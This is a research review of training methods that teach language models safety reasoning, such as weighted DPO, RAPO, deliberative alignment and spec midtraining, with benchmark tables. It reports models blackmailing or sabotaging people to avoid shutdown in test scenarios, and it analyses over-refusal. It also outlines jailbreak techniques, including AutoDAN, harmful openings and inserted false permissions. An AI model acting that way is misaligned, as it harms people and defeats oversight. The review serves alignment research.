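In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) put the reasoning before the answer, so that it could influence the answer. They first used SFT on 4,000 harmful requests and 16,000 ordinary instructions, with reasoning written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o had already seen the answer when it wrote the reasoning, as the writer had in rationale-DPO, but the trained model sees only the request and has to produce the reasoning first.

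In about 15% of the unsafe responses that remained, the reasoning and the final answer disagreed, with one safe and the other harmful. An ordinary DPO label covers the whole response and cannot show which part was at fault. The researchers therefore sampled five responses to each of a set of disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public jailbreak collection. GPT-4o scored the reasoning, the answer and the full response for harm, from 0 to 1. Two responses formed a pair if their full scores differed by more than 0.5, with the safer one as the chosen response. Let d_r be the chosen reasoning's harm score minus the rejected reasoning's, and d_a the same difference for the answers. Then

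w_r = d_r / (d_r + d_a) and w_a = d_a / (d_r + d_a)

loss = w_r L_r + w_a L_a

L_r is the DPO loss on only the reasoning tokens, and L_a is the loss on the answer tokens. If the reasoning scores are 0.1 and 0.2 and the answer scores are 0.0 and 0.9, the weights are 0.1 for the reasoning and 0.9 for the answer, so training concentrates on the answer, where the scores differ more.

Suppose instead that the chosen response has the more harmful reasoning, 0.3 against 0.1, with the same answers. The reasoning weight becomes −0.29, and training pushes the model towards the reasoning in the rejected response. Each part's weight depends on the harm scores for that part, not on whether the reasoning supports the answer.

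The weights also depend on scores that are hard to get right. When Hu and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions, its new scores correlated at 0.91 with the old ones for answers but at only 0.58 for reasoning. Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels in *Beyond Safe Answers*, and all six were less accurate on reasoning than on answers. GPT-4o did best, at 85% on reasoning and 90% on answers.

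### Which comparison isolates the new loss

The table shows average harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench's plain requests and their 20 variations.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, ordinary instructions only | 39.7% | 32.0% | 33.6% | 41.0% |
| The same, with reasoning | 28.5% | 24.0% | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| SFT, direct refusals included | 26.0% | 11.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
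| The same, with reasoning | 7.6% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Weighted DPO | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The SFT rows give the cleanest comparison because the requests stay the same and only the reasoning is added. Reasoning lowered harmful compliance in all four models, by 4 to 24 percentage points when the data included refusals. It also helped when the data included no refusals. GPT-4o was instructed to explain why each harmless request was safe, so the models trained without refusals may have learned to check a request before answering.

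The two DPO rows differ in starting model and data as well as loss. Ordinary DPO started from the model trained on direct refusals and used preference pairs from BeaverTails, an older safety dataset. Weighted DPO started from the model trained on reasoned refusals and used the new WildJailbreak pairs. Hu and colleagues compared the two losses on the same data only for Llama-3.1-8B, where harmful compliance was 1.83% with ordinary DPO and 0.81% with weighted DPO. Requests in codes and ciphers account for about four-fifths of that gap, and their large spread suggests that a single encoding was responsible. On all other requests, the rates were about 1.2% with ordinary DPO and 1.0% with weighted DPO. The weighting may well help, but this is weak evidence. Ordinary DPO after direct refusals reached 1.00% in the same model, so training on reasoned refusals made no clear difference once DPO followed.

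The paper also reports that ordinary DPO reduces general knowledge, citing Mistral's fall from 48.3% to 41.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The results for Llama-2-7B after DPO have the same average and spread as Mistral's, to two decimals, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

False refusal is a bigger gap. All the weighted-DPO pairs came from harmful requests, although WildJailbreak also contains harmless ones written in the same style. A model could fit these pairs by refusing everything, and MMLU questions are too unlike harmful requests to show whether it had begun to refuse harmless requests that resemble them.

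When Hu and colleagues added text to the prompt that was meant to make Llama-3.2-3B skip its reasoning, its compliance with harmful requests rose only from 0.58% to 0.76%. This shows robustness, as they say, but it also means the model can hardly depend much on its reasoning to refuse these requests.

### Disabling the heads that matter for reasoning

Hu and colleagues motivated their method with an experiment on finished chat models, which they take as proof that existing refusals are superficial. They fitted two sets of linear probes to the models' attention heads, which move information between tokens. One set separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other, the reasoning probes, separated commonsense questions followed by a correct answer from those followed by a wrong one. They then zeroed the weights of the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers that had the most accurate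 reasoning probes.

The accuracy of reasoning probes in the later layers fell from over 60% to about 50%, which is chance, while that of safety probes stayed near 100%. The models' behaviour changed in the same way. Llama-2-7B's score on the commonsense questions dropped from 41.4% to 23.8%, close to guessing among five options, while its share of safe responses to harmful requests went from 100% to 99.6%.

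The first difficulty is how the heads were chosen. In those 11 layers, the reasoning probes scored near chance before anything was disabled. Each probe had 300 test examples, so about a tenth of uninformative heads would score 54% or more by luck. The chosen heads may therefore have been close to a random sample, and disabling a tenth of the early heads could disrupt many abilities. The paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen heads.

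The safety probes are also a weak measure. Their harmful requests came from safety datasets and their harmless ones from Natural Questions, a set of factual search queries. The two groups differ in style as well as harm, so a probe that is nearly perfect from the first layer may be detecting style, a signal simple enough to survive considerable damage. Maruyama and Pace's first test has the same weakness.

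The behavioural result is harder to dismiss, since models that had lost much of their commonsense accuracy still responded safely to plain harmful requests. But those requests are the easiest to refuse, and vague or irrelevant responses from a damaged model also count as safe. Disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would have been a better test. Answering commonsense questions is also a different skill from judging who might get hurt, so a model could lose the first skill and still base its refusals on the second.

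### Preferring a correct judgement

SAFER, first published under the name ERPO, trains a model to judge a request's safety before answering it. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *ERPO*, had GPT-4o write correct judgements that cite rules from 14 categories of risk. They then got another model, DeepSeek-V3, to argue that the same harmful requests were safe. After an SFT stage, DPO used these texts in a ranking:

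1. a correct judgement followed by a safe answer
2. a wrong start that the model corrects, followed by the same safe answer
3. a wrong judgement followed by a harmful answer

The top two options end in the same answer, so comparing them rewards only better reasoning. For harmless requests, helpful answers and brief judgements rank higher.

The benchmarks included AutoDAN, which automatically searches for jailbreak wording, and two sets of questions about dangerous chemistry and biology. Some of those questions identify a molecule only by a text notation for its structure. If a request to make sarin uses this notation, it contains no alarming words, so the model has to work out what the substance is. The table shows harmful compliance for Llama-3-8B, trained from the base model.

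| Training | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, AutoDAN | SciKnowEval | SciSafeEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 47.5% | 57.5% | 58.6% | 97.2% |
| SAFER, SFT stage only | 11.3% | 1.3% | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| SAFER, SFT and DPO | 0% | 1.3% | 6.7% | 36.2% |

Nearly all the protection against AutoDAN came from SFT on reasoning. The preference stage made its largest difference on the scientific requests. These were partly familiar, because the training data contained 4,000 preference pairs about molecules and proteins. A model could have learned from those pairs to refuse requests because they contain structural notation. Testing it on requests about harmless molecules in the same notation would show whether it did.

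SAFER did not make the model more cautious, at least on ordinary harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The chat version of Llama-3-8B responded appropriately to 88.5% of XSTest prompts before training, 92.5% after SAFER's SFT stage and 97% after its DPO stage. Ordinary DPO reached 90%.

A smaller experiment had the opposite result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Command, Cultivate*, sampled reasoned responses from a Llama-3-8B model and preferred those whose final verdict on the request was correct. They used 738 pairs, balanced between harmful and harmless requests. On 210 disguised harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 90.5% to 95.2%. On 210 similarly disguised harmless requests, the share that the model did not refuse fell from 90.5% to 86.6%. That is about ten more correct refusals and eight more false ones, which looks like a general shift towards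 refusing. The quality of the reasoning earned no separate credit, which may partly explain the difference from SAFER. The tests also differ, since XSTest's prompts are short and undisguised.

### Rewarding reasoning that suits the risk

*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, not preference pairs. It starts from the observation that safety reasoning takes up more of a model's thinking when the model refuses (37% on plain SORRY-Bench requests) than when it gives a harmful answer (18%). This need not mean that more safety reasoning causes refusal. Refusing could itself raise the share, because a model that is going to refuse does not need to work out how to do the task.

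Their training begins with SFT, which teaches the model to open its thinking with a safety analysis. The model then samples several responses to each request, and training reinforces those with above-average reward:

reward = R(reasoning) + G(answer)

The original model, given special instructions, acts as the judge. It sets R to 1 if the analysis is as detailed as the request calls for, 0 if it is superficial or excessive, and −1 if it is missing or incoherent. G is 1 for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

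Wei and colleagues trained versions with each reward alone. For Qwen3-1.7B, harmful compliance on WildJailbreak was 70.9% before training and 36.1% after the SFT stage. Adding only the reasoning reward lowered it to 34.4%, adding only the answer reward lowered it to 22.3%, and adding both lowered it to 15.8%. Rewarding good safety analysis alone barely reduced harmful compliance, but it helped more when the answer was also rewarded, perhaps because the model then had an incentive to use the analysis.

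WildJailbreak is a fairly familiar test for this model, since 300 of the model's training requests came from WildTeaming, the project that produced the benchmark. On SORRY-Bench's disguised requests, which come from elsewhere, harmful compliance fell from 49.5% to 3.7%. Against two attacks that keep rewriting a request until it works, compliance was 17% and 19%, about the same as for a rival method that uses SFT to train models to infer the user's intent (14% and 21%). Compliance with harmless XSTest requests also fell, from 97.6% to 91.2%.

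### Rewarding the link

A loss can reward a good reason, a good answer, or an answer that follows from the reason. Yun and colleagues' method, SaLT-DPO, comes closest to rewarding the third. It samples five responses, scores the reasoning and the answer of each separately for safety, and adds a joint score equal to the lower of the two.

| Method | Reason | Answer | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
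| Rationale-DPO | Rewarded, but written after the answers | Rewarded | Not rewarded |
| Weighted DPO | Rewarded if less harmful | Rewarded | Not rewarded |
| SAFER | Rewarded if the judgement is correct | Rewarded | Indirect, since judgement and answer always agree in the data |
| RAPO | Rewarded if detailed enough | Rewarded | Not rewarded, since the two scores are simply added |
| SaLT-DPO | Rewarded if safe | Rewarded | Rewarded only in the sense that both must be safe |

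SaLT-DPO's joint score had few errors left to correct. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave safe reasoning and then a harmful answer on 0.64% of one benchmark's requests, or about two responses, compared with none when the score was included. The separate score for reasoning had a much larger effect. Without that score, attacks that supply a harmful opening succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the full method. The full method also reduced the model's compliance with harmless XSTest requests from 95.6% to 74.4%.

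The reasoning and the answer can each be safe without being connected. "This could be dangerous", followed by a stock apology, would score well on both for any harmful request. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward somewhat harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer, on the theory that a model can better tell whether a harmful reading of a request applies after exploring it. In one of the paper's examples, the model works through the steps of a blackmail scheme and then declines with a stock apology.

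DPO could reward the link between reasoning and answer with pairs that share their reasoning and differ only in the answer. The shared reasoning cancels in the loss, so training would act only on which answer follows it. The chosen answer would be the refusal if the conclusion is that the neighbour has not agreed to the hack, and the helpful answer if the conclusion is that the neighbour has agreed. SAFER's data contain no such pairs, because a correct judgement never precedes a harmful answer.

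But a model trained to follow its reasoning will also follow bad reasoning. Anyone who could insert a false line about the neighbour's permission could stop the model from refusing. Yun's team and Kim and Kumar's team both want models to resist such tampering. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which a poorly aligned model's internal refusal signal stays high through most of its reasoning and then drops in the last few tokens before the answer. A tighter link between reasoning and answer would help in that case.

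Changing the facts in the request avoids some of this conflict. For example, one request could ask for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and a matched request could come from the neighbour who owns it. The correct reasoning and answer would both change because the owner consents only in the second case, and training would not need to teach the model to trust whatever reasoning appears in its context. Any of these losses could use such pairs, though none requires them. The model might still infer consent directly from the request and ignore its written reasoning, but its refusals would then depend on the right fact.

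## Teaching reasons through advice and documents

Besides putting reasons in refusals or preference pairs, developers can teach them through the text of a safety policy, advice to people facing moral problems, or documents about how a model should behave. The main studies of these methods use supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or further pre-training, not refusal pairs. Most also test whether an AI agent misbehaves on its own initiative, not whether a model refuses a user's request.

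### Training from the text of a policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) is the forerunner. It describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety specifications and trained them to reason about those specifications before answering.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe how researchers now apply the procedure to smaller models. A strong reasoning model receives a request and the policy for that type of harm, then writes its reasoning and an answer. The researchers delete the policy, filter the responses with a reward model, and use SFT to train a second model on the remaining responses. The second model therefore has to apply the policy without seeing it. Reinforcement learning often follows. Wang's guided reasoning worked in much the same way but used general guidelines instead of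 a policy.

When Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small chat models this way, the models still gave some unsafe answers. Many requests that got an unsafe answer on one try got safe answers on more than half of eight tries. The unsafe answers produced internal activations closer to those of the original model, so the researchers attribute them to behaviour that remained after training. Choosing whichever of eight answers looked least like the original model cut harmful compliance by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. The researchers' explanation is less certain than this reduction, because training of this kind changes a model most where it teaches refusal, so an answer that complies would look more like the original model whatever caused it.

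*PolicyAlign*, from June 2026, trains from the policy without collecting model answers in advance. A strong model writes requests that would break the policy. The model in training answers them without seeing the policy, and a copy of it that does see the policy supplies a target for each token:

loss = Σ KL(π(·|x, y_before) ‖ π_copy(·|x, C, y_before))

Here x is the request, C is the policy, and y_before is the part of the model's own answer before the current token. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the sum runs over every token in the answer. Because each token has its own target instead of DPO's shared weight, an explanation late in an answer can still produce a training signal.

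The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fortress, like WildJailbreak, contains adversarial harmful requests.

| Method | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Harmful compliance, Fortress | Compliance with harmless requests, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62% | 61% | 94% |
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 33% | 43% | 85% |
| SFT on safe answers based on the policy | 14% | 18% | 82% |
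| PolicyAlign | 12% | 15% | 89% |

PolicyAlign was slightly safer than SFT and refused fewer harmless requests. It also refused fewer of them than the untrained model with the policy in its prompt, which is odd because PolicyAlign trains a model to imitate one prompted that way. A likely explanation is that all the training requests broke the policy, so the model had no examples of extra caution on harmless requests to copy.

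None of this isolates the effect of reasons, because the SFT answers came from another model, while PolicyAlign trains on the model's own text. That difference alone could reduce false refusals. A fairer test would run PolicyAlign twice, once with a policy that explains its rules and once with the explanations removed.

### Advice to people with dilemmas

Anthropic began studying how to teach models reasons after its researchers found in 2025 that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model on three scenarios that tempt an agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

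They first generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, kept only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained on them with SFT. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then sampled new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and respect human decisions, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant also resisted the temptation in these answers, but it discussed the ethics at more length. Training on these answers reduced misconduct to about 3%.

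The next dataset was less like the test. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant is not itself tempted. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

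| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, correct behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites the answers | not stated | 19% |

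Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well on the test as training on 85 million tokens of data modelled on it. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, so the advice probably taught it something more general than how to pass the test's three scenarios.

### Better reasons or better answers

The last row of the table makes it hard to read these figures as proof that reasons work and demonstrations don't. To write the advice, Claude drafted an answer after being told to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude then reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without the review and rewrite, misconduct was 19%, barely below the rate with no extra training.

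The first drafts were also advice about ethical problems, and assistants usually give reasons for such advice. If these drafts did, including reasons achieved little by itself. The rewriting could have improved the reasons, but it could also have changed the recommendation, removed errors, or made the answers more consistent with one another. Kutasov and colleagues describe the step as raising the quality of the answers, which could refer to any of these changes.

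The comparison between 15% and 3% has a similar problem. In a sample from the weaker dataset, an assistant that inspects boats refuses to sabotage a rival system and gives a short reason, that doing so would compromise its integrity. The instruction used to generate the stronger dataset also told the model to oppose deception, keep to established rules and leave final decisions to people. The resulting answers contain more reasoning, but they also show a more deferential assistant, and deference is close to what the test measures. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because the results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

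A cleaner experiment would train one group of models on the rewritten answers with only the explanations removed. Another group could train on the same recommendations with plausible but irrelevant reasons. If misconduct rose in both groups, the content of the original reasons would be the best explanation.

### Tools with nothing to do

Another of the team's experiments did not change any reasons. Anthropic's reinforcement learning for harmlessness had consisted mostly of chats in which a user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues added longer, more varied system prompts and definitions of tools the model could call. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. The model still improved slightly but noticeably faster on the three misconduct scenarios.

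This seems to correct a shortcut. If tools never appear in harmlessness training, their absence predicts when caution earns a reward, and a model can learn to be careful only in plain chat. Adding unused tools breaks that link, much as crossed examples weaken the trigger in the two-feature model. But the researchers changed the system prompts at the same time, which may explain some of the improvement. Some of the new prompts described circumstances that would make it acceptable to help with the harmful request, which gave the model practice in judging facts as well as a less familiar setting.

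The result is relevant to refusals because the training consisted of harmful requests from users. It suggests that caution learned in chat can fail to carry over to agentic tasks when training covers too few situations, and that wider coverage helps even without added explanations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, likewise report that training on realistic scenarios improved behaviour outside the training domains. Varied training may therefore provide some of the benefits developers hope to get from teaching reasons.

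### One set of cheese preferences, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) put the reasons in documents that the model is trained on before it learns to chat. A model spec is a developer's written account of how a model should behave. Midtraining is an extra stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. In this paper, it uses artificial documents that discuss the spec and the thinking behind it. The documents resemble ordinary pre-training text and do not teach the model how to answer a user.

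Researchers wrote two specs that favoured the same cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, for different reasons. One spec said that affordable things are better, and the other appealed to American culture. They midtrained one copy of a Llama 3.1-8B base model on each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats that expressed the cheese preferences. The model trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the model trained on the American culture spec endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions.

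Refusal pairs have the same ambiguity. If documents can determine which reason a model learns, a developer could keep the pairs unchanged and first train the model on documents that explain them.

But did the documents change what the models learned from the cheese chats, or simply teach the values directly? Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

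interaction = T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly a model expresses the value. If the documents and the chats have separate effects that simply add up, the interaction is zero. It is positive if the documents make the chats teach the value more effectively. Of 12 tests (six models, two values), six gave a clearly positive result, one was marginal, and five could not be told apart from zero. Llama, the model family in the original study, showed an interaction for American values (0.16) but not for affordability (−0.04). The effect probably exists, but it is much less dependable than the original demonstration suggests. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the materials and trained each version only once, which could account for some of the inconsistency.

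### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues then tried midtraining on scenarios in which a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. The spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify harmful means. For comparison, they used SFT on conversations with written reasoning, based on the first stage of deliberative alignment. The table shows how often the agents misbehaved, with Baines and colleagues' measurements of the same models in brackets.

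| Model | Before training | Reasoning demonstrations only | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% (67%) | 48% (48%) | 5% (3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% (51%) | 14% (14%) | 7% (11%) |

The result for Qwen2.5 is large and held up when another team measured it. For Qwen3, the documents' advantage over demonstrations alone shrank from seven points to about three. When Li and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations, up to 80,000, demonstrations with written reasoning caught up with the combined method in Qwen3, and both came close to zero misconduct. Documents may therefore do more to reduce the number of demonstrations needed than to teach something demonstrations can't, although a harder test might still show a difference between the two methods. Midtraining did have the practical advantage that it beat reasoning demonstrations alone even when the demonstrations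 that followed it had no written reasoning.

Anthropic has used a similar method on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. They are unsure why the stories worked, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

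OpenAI had less encouraging results with midtraining. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tend to disappear during later reasoning training, with no clear gains on more realistic tests.

### Bare, explained and more detailed rules

The blackmail experiment compared training with documents to training without them. These conditions differed in many ways, so the effect cannot be attributed to the reasons in the documents. Li and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled comparison. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third added many narrower rules until it was as long as the second. All three used the same amount of training data.

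Both longer specs reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules, so explanation was not the only thing that helped. An explanation and a detailed sub-rule can convey some of the same information. For example, "Do not break into a network without its owner's consent" is narrower than "do not help with hacking", and it also shows that the owner's consent matters.

The explained rules did better on one failure, in which a model reinterprets a rule to excuse a harmful action. The table gives the rates.

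| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| More detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Explained rules | 2% | 0% |

This is to be expected if knowing the reason for a rule limits how far a model can stretch it. An agent can more easily decide that leaking a document isn't serious if it knows only the rule "avoid serious harm" and not whom the rule protects.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found no such benefit. They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, each on one of three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm. The first constitution gave no reason for the rules, the second required the model to follow them because the constitution assigns them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful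 answers to requests rewritten as maths problems.

This experiment is one of the few here that test harmful requests. After 60 steps, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in the maths format without constitution training, and to 60% with it. By 120 steps the rates were about the same. The reason given for the rules made little difference, and the model with value-based rules argued its way around them about as often as the others. A model trained without the rule against harm gave harmful answers at about the same rate as the other constitution-trained models in the early stages, so the delay did not depend on that rule.

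Khursheed and colleagues tested a strange reason, though. In their value-based constitution, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That reason does not mention victims and gives little help in deciding whether a particular request would hurt anyone. They also trained only one model on each constitution, and the later training directly rewarded harmful answers, which is a severe test for any explanation. Their result is evidence against the idea that attaching just any value to a rule is enough to keep a model following it, but it is weaker evidence about reasons that identify what is wrong with a request.

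### When the examples disagree with the reasons

Real preference data contain errors and conflicting judgements, so a model has to keep applying a reason it was taught even when some training examples contradict it. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented shipping business in which a model assigns crews to trade runs. They midtrained the model on documents about a charter under which cost is irrelevant, then used supervised fine-tuning on 8,192 assignments for which the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After they replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

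The documents offered more protection in their version of the blackmail experiment. With 2% of the examples reversed, Qwen2.5's misconduct rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining and from 44% to 65% without it. The midtrained model was still much safer, but its misconduct rose by about as much as the other model's.

These percentages may not apply to refusal pairs, but they are a reason for caution about datasets where far more than 2% of the labels conflict with the stated policy. Kumar and colleagues counted most of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. Documents that explain why a model should refuse would have to counteract all of those pairs.

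Reasons also only partly helped models follow rules that the examples left out. In another version of the shipping task, the documents covered seven rules, but the fine-tuning examples required only five. Midtraining raised compliance with the two missing rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in Gemma-3-27B. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of those two rules in the documents with general descriptions. For refusals, the equivalent would be a policy that covers forgery and burglary, followed by pairs about burglary alone. On this evidence, the model would probably refuse some forgery requests but comply with many others.

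### A replication on Gemini

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried both approaches on Gemini 3 Flash. They midtrained it on documents about a list of desirable traits, fine-tuned it on chats in which the assistant showed those traits, or did both. The chats were single exchanges, mostly advice on difficult situations. The tests deliberately differed from these chats and included long conversations with a deluded therapy client, as well as scenarios with agents under pressure to break rules.

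Fine-tuning on chats improved behaviour on all four tests, by what the team calls mild to significant amounts. Midtraining helped on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the chats, but the team spent weeks getting it to work, and early versions could recite the traits without showing them in conversation. Training on good examples can evidently carry over to unfamiliar cases without special documents. But these chats can't be counted as examples without reasons, because the team rewrote the answers to express each trait, much as Anthropic had rewritten its advice.

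The chats also taught surface habits. One early dataset was supposed to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was vague. Every example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". The dataset contained too few examples where asking was wrong. A model trained only on harmful requests can learn to refuse everything for the same reason.

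Google DeepMind also provides the only direct evidence here about preference pairs. For each prompt, the team paired an answer that showed the trait with one written without the trait in its instructions. Ordinary DPO mainly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely instead of making the chosen ones more likely. A modified version that limits this effect sometimes did slightly better than SFT, but it was harder to tune, and the team decided it wasn't worth using. These were not refusal pairs, but the result gives no sign that the contrast between answers adds much once the chosen answers are good.

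### From agents' misconduct to users' requests

An agent that considers blackmail came up with the harmful idea itself and has its own goal at stake. A model that receives a harmful request has to work out what somebody else intends and who might get hurt. Training could easily improve the first kind of judgement without improving the second. Unlike the balloon question, the misconduct tests also don't check whether a model has become wary of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

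Examples with the same correct decision can teach very different behaviour depending on the text around the decision, and this is the finding that carries over best. Kim and Kim's results with rationale-only answers suggest the same is true for refusals. The effect sizes are unlikely to carry over, because the drop from 22% to 3% reflects one model's starting weakness in three scenarios.

Anthropic's rewriting step could be adapted to preference training by making the rewritten refusal the chosen answer and the first draft the rejected one. Since both answers refuse, the pair would reward only the improvement. But two refusals of the same request may be very similar, and Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of similar answers can make a model refuse less.

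Researchers could adapt the cheese design with less risk by moving the two reasons against wifi hacking, lack of consent and illegality, out of the chosen answers and into documents. Two copies of a base model would each read documents about one of the reasons, then train on identical refusal pairs about hacking. If the documents determine which reason a model learns from the pairs, the model that read about consent should help only with a hack that the neighbour has approved. The model that read about the law should help with a hack in an invented country where hacking is legal, even if the neighbour there has not agreed.

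## Whether the stated reason drives the refusal

A model that refuses to hack a neighbour's wifi may explain that the neighbour has not given permission. That explanation can be correct without being the cause of the refusal. The model could refuse because of the word "hack" and then produce whatever objection best fits the request. Refusing and explaining can be separated. When researchers disable a model's refusal, it can still explain harm fairly well, and some models reason correctly about a request and then answer it unsafely.

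### A fitting reason for a planted trigger

One way to test whether a stated reason drives a refusal is to add a suspected trigger to a harmless request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one of ten unrelated words to the end of harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B, a small chat model, almost never refused. The words came from the top of a ranking dominated by sexual terms, slurs and violent crime. They raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the user's request.

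The reason given in one of these refusals might seem apt to someone who reads that refusal alone. It may even be accurate in a sense, because a stray word in the request could lead the model to misjudge what the user wants and refuse on that basis. The text of the refusal doesn't show whether this happened or whether the word triggered the refusal directly.

A second experiment avoids the problem by keeping the meaning fixed. The researchers took harmless OR-Bench requests that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2. Both wordings make the same request, so an objection to the request can't explain the drop. However, language models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning. The eight models were also fully trained,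 so the results don't show whether preference pairs made them sensitive to the replaced words.

### Changing the fact that the reason cites

To test a stated reason, a researcher can change the fact it cites, leave the rest of the request alone and see whether the decision changes. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a general version of this test in *Walk the Talk?*. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 preferred a woman to a man for a nursing job in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman in 70%. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

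For each fact in a question, Matton and colleagues compare how much changing it shifts the answers with how often the explanations cite it. Explanations are faithful to the extent that the two measures correlate. For refusals, the first measure can be as simple as

effect = P(refuse | original request) − P(refuse | request with the fact changed)

The figures below are invented. They describe a model that usually refuses to hack a neighbour's wifi and usually gives lack of consent as its reason.

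| Change to the request | Refusal before | Refusal after | Effect | Refusals that cite this feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour has agreed | 98% | 94% | 4 points | 90% |
| "Hack into" becomes "get onto" | 98% | 58% | 40 points | 0% |

This model's explanations are good ethics and a poor guide to its decisions.

The test can mislead in both directions. A model that refuses because of both consent and the law may still refuse when only one fact changes. It may also disbelieve the user, since a burglar can claim permission too. Stating the fact in the system prompt, where the developer vouches for it, would reduce that problem. If refusals do fall, the model may have learned only that the word "permission" makes any request acceptable. A control could check for this by mentioning an irrelevant permission, such as the neighbour agreeing to lend a ladder.

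### Which reasons models give

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified the refusals of 16 models, each given the same 200 harmful requests. The models refused 77% of the time. They gave an ethical reason (a category that includes harm and illegality) in 70% of those refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited their own rules or policies in 6%, and claimed to be unable to help in 1%.

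Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B also mostly refused without a reason. GPT-4o and the two Llama models were among the older models tested, and their refusals often followed a template.

The study codes the words of each refusal and never changes a fact in the request, so it doesn't establish that Claude refuses for ethical reasons and GPT-4o does not. GPT-4o could take consent into account and still produce a stock apology, and Claude could react to a trigger and then write a thoughtful paragraph. Only 3% of refusals put a request-specific explanation before the first refusing phrase. If a model writes no reasoning beforehand, an explanation that comes after "I can't help" cannot have caused those words, though both could result from the same judgement.

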